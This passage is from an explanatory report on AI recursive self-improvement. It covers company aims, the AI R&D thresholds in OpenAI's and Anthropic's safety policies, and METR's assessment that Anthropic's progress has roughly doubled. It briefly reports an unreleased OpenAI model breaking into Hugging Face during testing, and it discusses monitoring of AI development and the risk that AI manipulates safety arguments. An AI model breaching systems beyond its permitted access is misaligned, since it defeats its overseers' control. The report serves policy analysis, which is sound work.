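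Google DeepMind's researchers do take the broad version seriously. Genewein and colleagues analyse it as one of four routes to superintelligence, but forecasting these routes doesn't commit the company to any of them. Judging by its statements and published systems, Google DeepMind is therefore towards the narrow end, and its interest in the broad version is mostly theoretical so far.

### From xAI to the start-ups

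Other AI companies differ in how much of the work of improving AI they want to automate and in what they expect from automating it.

| Company | How it describes the aim | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence", with limits on autonomy | Wants the outcome of the broad version but not an autonomous system |
| Google DeepMind | An automated researcher, models that keep learning, and other routes | Mostly narrow |
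| Anthropic | A trend that may end in AI building its own successor | Narrow in practice, broad as a forecast |
| OpenAI | A supervised AI researcher by March 2028, and "full RSI" at some later point | Narrow milestones on the way to a broader aim |
| xAI | Fully automated model improvement by 2027 at the latest | A closed loop, with no stated end point |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Closing the loop to automate the scientific method | Broad |

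Microsoft's goal is the hardest to classify. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wants superintelligence that serves people and is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", according to the Associated Press. He rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". These limits apply to the finished system, and a company could in principle use a highly automated research process to build an AI with little autonomy. But people would have to make sure that the process kept to those limits, so Suleyman's aim fits best with a self-improvement loop that people can still interrupt.

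Elon Musk is much less cautious. He said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" at his company xAI, and that each Grok model is built by the one before. He said the process wasn't yet fully automatic, but might be by the end of 2026 and would be no later than 2027. That date is earlier than OpenAI's, and the goal is more demanding, since OpenAI's automated researcher is supposed to work under supervision. Musk's statement that each model builds the next needs the same careful reading as OpenAI's about GPT‑5.3‑Codex. If people still choose the experiments and approve the results, the previous model has only helped to build its successor, which is true at every company in the table.

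Some start-ups begin with the broad goal. Richard Socher had not publicly named his company when he spoke to Axios in January. It is now called Recursive Superintelligence, after both the process and its expected result. Socher's reasoning was that "AI is code, and AI can code." He said that if someone closes that loop "in a correct way", AI could automate the scientific method and help humanity.

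The slogan is only partly true of current models. An AI can rewrite the code around a model, but improving the model itself also takes data, chips and experiments. Socher's hope for science depends on the fifth premise of the argument for an intelligence explosion, that skill at designing AI brings skill at everything else. An AI could become excellent at improving AI research and still have to wait months for the results of a biology experiment.

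Start-ups also have a different reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to talk about the broad version. A company that already sells a frontier model profits from the narrow version if it can release its next model a few months earlier. A start-up has no such model, so investors who value it at billions of dollars are presumably paying for the chance that its self-improvement loop will let it catch up with much larger rivals. Its founders therefore have a strong incentive to sound confident, whether or not they are right.

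Sakana AI's "RSI Lab" sounds as ambitious as Socher's company, but its name doesn't show whether it is pursuing the narrow or the broad version. The firm earlier collaborated on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrote their own code while the underlying language model stayed the same. If the lab continues in that direction, it could make agents much better without training a more capable model. To count as pursuing the broad version, it would also have to improve the model and show that the improved model was better at finding the next improvement.

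## Thresholds for self-improvement in the companies' safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written safety policies that set capability thresholds for AI R&D, which are levels of ability or acceleration that call for extra measures. Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework. These thresholds are the most exact definitions of self-improvement that the companies have given. A company can describe its goals loosely, but its staff need to be able to apply the definitions in a safety policy, because the company has said what it will do once a model meets them.

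OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for how much AI progress can speed up before they must respond. One way to reach OpenAI's highest threshold is to make progress five times as fast as in 2024, and the company must then stop development, at least temporarily. Anthropic's threshold is lower, at twice the previous speed, but reaching it mostly leads to safety work and published reports.

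### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first concerns biological and chemical weapons, the second concerns cyberattacks, and the third is AI self-improvement, the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI is concerned that faster research could produce new abilities before its staff can find and reduce the risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI.

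A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a High standard of security. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company, but it lists no such step for self-improvement. OpenAI treats the High level for self-improvement mostly as a deadline for making progress on the safety research and security that the next level will require.

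The assistant in this definition is more experienced than the "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026, so having the intern doesn't show whether OpenAI has reached High. OpenAI also doesn't explain how to measure the equivalence. One could compare how much researchers get done with the model and with a human assistant, but nobody is likely to hire an engineer for every researcher to make that comparison.

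A model reaches the Critical level when it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two tests is enough:

- **Leading indicator:** the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months.

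OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the same progress took about twenty weeks in 2024. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The lagging indicator is slow: if "several months" means four, a lab will have made twenty months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before it is sure that the threshold applies. OpenAI therefore needs the leading indicator to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman". Models already beat people at some narrow research tasks. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that if OpenAI means something different in kind, it should state the criterion. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not explaining what a Critical standard of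 safeguards is, which is a serious gap because the length of the halt depends on those safeguards.

By OpenAI's own definitions, "full RSI", which the company says it doesn't yet know how to reach safely, would presumably be Critical. The automated researcher planned for March 2028 would be too, if it turned out to be superhuman. OpenAI is thus working towards an ability that it has promised not to develop further without safeguards it hasn't yet specified. To keep that promise, it needs to have the safeguards ready by about the same date as the researcher.

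OpenAI's treatment of Astra gives some idea of how a Critical designation works in practice, though the designation was for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training aimed at deployment for about two weeks and put its largest frontier run on hold. The company also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% extra compute. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards under which the company would release it. The designation meant delays and extra compute for OpenAI, but the company released Astra within the month.

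The same episode shows that a company's safeguards can depend on how capable it thinks its models are. According to Constantin, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI hadn't been running the monitoring on that model because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do.

### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

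The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for automated R&D in any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI. For now Anthropic tests only for AI R&D, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could quickly bring about all the other dangers.

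There are again two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
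2. It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, so that if the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress is a larger change than it sounds, because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, compute and software each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years in one would mean growth of

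$9 \times 9 = 81$

If compute still grows only threefold, software has to improve by the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of software progress ($3^3$). To double overall progress through software alone, AI must therefore triple the rate of software progress. With Lifland's estimates of actual growth rates, software would need to improve about 2.8 times as fast, and researchers' uplift would have to be larger than that.

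OpenAI's fivefold pace corresponds to growth of $9^5$, or about 59,000 times a year, from the same ninefold baseline. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts model generations rather than effective compute, but a lab could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's lagging indicator.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do at the threshold from what it thinks every company should do. Its own plans include running ambitious research projects on security and logging all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for signs of misconduct by staff or models. It also plans to test Claude's behaviour systematically and publish regular Risk Reports, with outside review.

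Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. A company should make a strong argument that nobody, including spies, governments and its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic asks for an especially high standard of evidence because by then AI may have done much of the research behind the safety argument and might have manipulated it. But it says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

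Anthropic has committed to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It has also committed to delaying if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk well, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic could still choose to pause then, and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

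### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Ability or pace? | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability, judged by its effect on researchers | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | High-standard security |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | Ability | Human research scientists | Development stops until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | Pace | Progress in 2024 | The same |
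| Anthropic, substitution | Ability | Anthropic's whole research staff, within five times the cost | Safety work, Risk Reports and, in some situations, a delay |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace, plus a judgement about its cause | Progress without significant help from AI: the expected rate and the fastest sustained one | The same |

OpenAI's baseline has the advantage of being a fixed year, 2024. Anthropic's is harder to determine, because someone has to decide when AI began to contribute significantly and estimate how fast progress would be now without it. But Anthropic's is better for judging how much AI speeds up progress, because a company that buys far more chips than it did in 2024 may beat that year's pace with little help from AI.

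The companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

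Outsiders have a larger role at Anthropic. The company must get an external review if a report covers a model past the threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge it. It has also sought reviews when it didn't have to. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The post argues that independent bodies should decide when a company has crossed the line, since the company profits from continuing.

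### Two years of progress in one

Suppose a lab normally increases its effective compute ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and has never sustained a faster rate. This year the increase is 81-fold, partly because of AI.

How much AI contributed depends on where the growth came from. If compute grew threefold as usual, software grew 27-fold, and the lab's human staff hardly changed, AI is the obvious explanation. The lab has then crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy, provided the trend points to further acceleration.

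In the other version, the lab bought many more chips, so compute and software each grew ninefold. The extra chips then account for half of the extra progress, and AI for at most the other half. Whether the lab has doubled its expected rate depends on what it expected. If it expected the extra chips but no help from AI, it would have forecast 9 × 3 = 27-fold growth, or a year and a half of normal progress. Two years' worth is only a third more than that, so the lab hasn't crossed the threshold. If it expected the old trend to continue, it has doubled its expected rate, and the answer depends on whether half of the extra progress is enough to make the doubling "substantially" attributable to automation. Anthropic gives no figure for this.

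The two versions differ less under OpenAI's policy. A generational improvement that took twenty weeks in 2024 would take ten, and the lagging indicator requires four, so neither version meets it. The lab could still be at Critical if its agents were superhuman scientists, but the pace wouldn't show whether they were. It has very probably reached High in the first version, since an assistant for each researcher would hardly triple software progress, and it may well have reached High in the second. After the same year, OpenAI could therefore check its security and carry on, while Anthropic could conclude that it had crossed its most serious threshold for AI research.

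### What a crossed threshold is evidence of

All of these tests concern how much research AI can do or how fast capabilities are improving. They are well suited to detecting narrow recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's acceleration test covers both conditions of the narrow version: that progress is faster and that AI is the reason. But the broad version requires gains that sustain themselves, which measurements of the present pace cannot establish.

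An AI could meet these thresholds without an intelligence explosion under way. In the imaginary lab with no people in it, AI does all the research, so it could meet Anthropic's substitution test and, if the lab's agents are superhuman, OpenAI's leading indicator. Both companies would then have to act, even though the lab's progress slows with each new model.

A broad loop can also begin before the pace of progress reaches any of the thresholds. Suppose each new model raises the pace by 20% and makes the next gain possible. The pace wouldn't reach double the baseline until the fourth model ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$) or five times the baseline until the ninth ($1.2^9 \approx 5.16$). Anthropic could catch the loop earlier, because its threshold also applies when it *expects* a doubling, but only if it trusted its forecast.

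Anthropic's threshold comes closest to testing for the broad version, because it requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this has been hard to turn into a usable test. OpenAI's requirement that the faster pace last several months is a weaker test of the broad version, because progress can stay fast without accelerating further.

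It is reasonable for a safety policy to err toward false alarms. A company that waited for proof that the self-improvement loop sustained itself would probably be too late to do much about it, whereas a false alarm leads to some months of extra precautions. But this means that a crossed threshold is a reason for caution and only weak evidence that superintelligence is coming.

### How the definitions have changed

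OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, put self-improvement in a broader category called "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The 2025 version gave self-improvement its own category because OpenAI saw a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration as a distinct danger that might be impossible to undo. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI also stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk to concentrate on the High and Critical levels. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August, OpenAI had decided that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and the company is now rewriting it.

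Anthropic has changed its definition more often. It added a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer had that threshold. Anthropic still has to explain the risks from misaligned models in its Risk Reports, which was the main duty attached to the threshold, but the policy no longer includes the early warning the threshold provided. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

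Version 3.0 described the remaining threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. In July it addressed the case where progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI has restored it to that rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because whatever is slowing progress may keep cancelling out the help from AI.

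That reasoning is sound if the aim is to detect an explosion. But AI would still account for half of the lab's progress in that position, and its staff might understand correspondingly less of the work. Both clarifications also ruled out the reading under which the threshold was easier to meet, at a time when the company was getting closer to it. Anthropic said the April change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

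Critics have objected more to the change in what Anthropic commits to do once a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this broke commitments many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

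Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one company might leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubt that any one company can slow down without regulation. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which careful companies pause while careless ones continue, hasn't yet arisen.

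The argument is plausible, but it makes the threshold least binding in a close race, when a company has the most reason to hurry. The company is then left mainly with a duty to tell the public, which works only if it can recognise that it has crossed the threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it is already in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had done so by mid-July.

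## How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic: METR's assessment

METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November 2026, along with the *Independent Assessment*, which covers whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Whether narrow recursive self-improvement is occurring depends on both answers.

### What METR could see

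METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company, and its forecasts for a future model.

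METR usually sees much less than it did in the autumn. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model on five tasks, and it didn't try to check whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its policies. In the autumn, it could follow models that Anthropic had never released. METR couldn't use these models and didn't ask to, but it had their benchmark scores and the dates when most employees got access. An outsider who watches only product launches can't tell whether a stronger model is already helping to build the next one.

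METR takes no payment from AI companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) say in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations. METR's *Updates* list about $71 million in new funding commitments for the six months to August. Anthropic did give METR free tokens for using its models, and METR used most of them to analyse the data. METR therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it would need Anthropic's cooperation to repeat the assessment.

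METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

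### An index made of benchmarks

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from an index of test scores. Because models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$\text{expected score} = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$

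Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If $a$ is 0.1, a model ten points more capable should score 73%, and one twenty points more capable 88%. Some models have scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, so the two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale.

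Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same method and adds the company's internal benchmarks. It first appeared in the documentation for Mythos Preview, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis by a statistical consultant. Other developers can't train for the internal tests, which should make the index harder to game, but outsiders can't rerun them. The number of tests also varies. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 used 11 evaluations, compared with 25 at earlier launches.

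METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, and estimates that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies that Anthropic's models previously gained about 15 points a year.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
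| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other defensible ways to analyse the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well but assume different distributions of task difficulty. These assumptions matter because nobody can directly observe how much harder one task is than another. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, a model that has just learned to do them has improved by less than its score suggests.

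METR has two explanations for why the figure is 1.4 with all developers' models, rather than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to how fast Anthropic has improved.

### A jump or a faster trend

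Before METR's assessment, the public scores could have reflected a single jump that would be followed by a return to the old pace. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on Epoch's index, or might have trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times the size.

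In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos with no other change, but thinks that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Including those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. When dprkay replotted the chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. So there was probably a lasting acceleration, but some of METR's 1.9 may come from Mythos being an unusually good model.

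The acceleration may also be limited to what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. In April 2026, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of AI progress it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress there hasn't sped up, although Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure. Much of AI research is harder to grade than any of these tests.

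METR's estimate of "about twice" is thus a judgement that most of its team shared after seeing all the evidence available to them, including evidence that isn't public. The index alone would support anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is the weakest step in the assessment, because it is impossible to tell from test scores alone why they rose. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index from any developer began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, before AI was increasing the output of Anthropic's engineers. Epoch AI links that change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A new training method can therefore nearly double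 the pace of improvement without AI doing much of the research.

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster, but others are harder to exclude. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

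METR thinks that other factors played a large role in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The 80% therefore applies to the pace at the end of the period, not to the whole year's extra progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Training compute is only part of what a company uses, since researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI let Anthropic's researchers produce more ideas, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas on. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour $L$, whether human or AI, and on compute for experiments, $K$:

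$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$

If AI triples research labour and the company also triples its compute for experiments, software improves three times as fast, an increase of twice the original pace. AI alone would have raised the pace to $3^{0.55} \approx 1.83$ times the original, and that gain of 0.83 is 41% of the full increase. The extra compute alone would have raised it to $3^{0.45} \approx 1.64$ times the original, so removing AI eliminates 68% of the increase. Both percentages are correct. They differ because labour and compute make each other more productive, and part of the gain occurs only when both increase.

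Some of the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR could therefore be about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given it more to test, one could credit AI with the whole gain. Separating AI's contribution from that of the extra chips still matters for forecasting, because a company can't triple its chips as easily as it can run more copies of a model. Knowing how much compute Anthropic devotes to experiments would help settle the question, but a company would want to keep that figure from its competitors.

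The redactions make this part of the assessment the hardest to check. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can recalculate the AECI trend, at least roughly, but have to take the 80% figure on trust. Publishing everything might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them.

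### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI substantially responsible.

METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

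The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate. But with uncertainty this large, an estimate of 1.97 is no evidence of which side of the threshold the true figure is on. The public version also left out Anthropic's doubts. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low.

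METR's review of the February risk report had likewise accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. Besides criticizing the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By August, this earlier acceleration had become the main issue.

Anthropic went further in the first week of November, telling prospective investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She argues that the policy's threshold is a doubled pace plausibly attributable to AI, and that METR found the pace had about doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI.

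That reading is natural, but METR's central figures don't quite establish it. The policy also requires the pace to be double what Anthropic would now expect *without* significant help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the actual pace is

$\dfrac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$

times that. If the pace has tripled and AI's share is the same, the result is $3 / 1.4 \approx 2.1$, which is over the line. Both are within METR's range. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, and METR is confident only about well-specified tasks.

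However, the threshold also applies if Anthropic expects a doubling, even before one is proven. An acceleration of 1.7 that is still increasing would soon reach 2, which fits the filing's word "imminently". Being slightly above or below the threshold makes little difference to how dangerous Anthropic's models are, but it affects which of the company's commitments apply.

### Why not ask the researchers?

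Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. This figure measures the uplift to individuals' work, not the acceleration of overall progress, so it doesn't contradict a doubled pace. Cotra estimates that researchers may need an uplift of roughly ten to double overall progress, and she finds it encouraging that the poll result is close to that. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

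METR has good reason to distrust such answers, because the developers in its earlier trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In that trial, sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, so the comparison didn't depend on the developers' impressions of their own speed.

Part of the explanation may be that code can look finished before it is, so developers may remember how quickly it appeared but forget the time they spent making it acceptable. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a related finding, that code from AI agents often passed automatic tests but rarely passed manual review. Newer agents do better, but in March 2026 METR found that project maintainers would still reject roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard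 benchmark.

The trial used AI from early 2025, so it would be a mistake to apply its result to Anthropic in October 2026. METR (2025) began a follow-up with about 40 developers. By February, METR (2026) thought that newer models probably did speed developers up, but it no longer trusted its method. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they declined to take part or didn't submit the tasks they most wanted its help with. A trial limited to the remaining tasks, where AI made the least difference, would underestimate its benefit.

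People who report their own uplift therefore tend to exaggerate it, while trials now tend to miss it. METR has tried other methods, such as analysing 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff's work with Claude Code to find an upper limit on the time saved. Redwood Research would rather survey only employees who clearly understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. That would remove some confusion, but it wouldn't show whether those employees judged their own uplift accurately.

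Another approach is to count discoveries rather than study how people work. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery, according to METR's *Notes*. People's impressions of their own productivity don't distort such a count. But like the AECI, it can't show by itself that AI caused an increase, since discoveries also become more frequent when more people look for them or have more computers. It also can't include the training methods that Anthropic and its competitors keep secret, which are the discoveries that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

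Testing the models directly is also becoming harder. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast in public models and getting harder to measure. As models improve, METR will depend more on internal data of the kind that Anthropic redacted.

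### One doubling, or the first of several

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that narrow recursive self-improvement is happening. AI does a growing share of Anthropic's research, and better models very probably arrive sooner because of it. This would be true even if the pace of research had risen by only 30% and AI had caused half of the rise. Some forecasters had expected no larger a rise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had predicted that research would speed up by a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

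As METR understands it, AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore mostly measured AI that helps people do research, and nobody can observe how recursive self-improvement would proceed without people.

METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would obviously stop the acceleration from continuing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says this finding covers the next year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks that AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he had expected, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling of the pace of research, achieved mainly with more research labour, refutes the strictest claims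 that a lack of compute for experiments holds everything back, but compute could still become the limit at three or five times the old pace.

Broad recursive self-improvement would require the pace of progress to keep rising because of AI's own improvements, and one year of scores is too short to show whether it does. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year on the AECI. They would have gained 30 points between October 2025 and October 2026 if the pace had doubled at the start and then stayed constant, or if it had climbed steadily from 15 points a year to 45. Halfway through the year, the two paths would be less than 4 points apart. By comparison, the uncertainty range in Epoch AI's estimate for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about 7 points wide on Epoch AI's own index. In the following year, the constant pace would add another 30 points and the climbing one 60.

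## When faster research feeds on itself: the mathematics of the loop

If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, its researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Whether progress keeps speeding up without more staff or chips depends on how much AI adds to research relative to how quickly research gets harder.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

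Cotra worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the uplift behind it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute, so it must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR was unsure how large the acceleration was and how much of it came from AI.

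As in Tadepalli's model, software progress depends on research labour $L$ and compute for experiments $K$. If the two matter equally, then

$\text{pace of software progress} \propto L^{0.5} \times K^{0.5}$

With the same compute, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so researchers would need to become 4 to 9 times as productive.

That is enough to reach the faster pace but not to stay there, because researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Companies used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips each year. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold after several months. She compares this to researchers having ten working days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten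 people would achieve less than one person with ten times as many days, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

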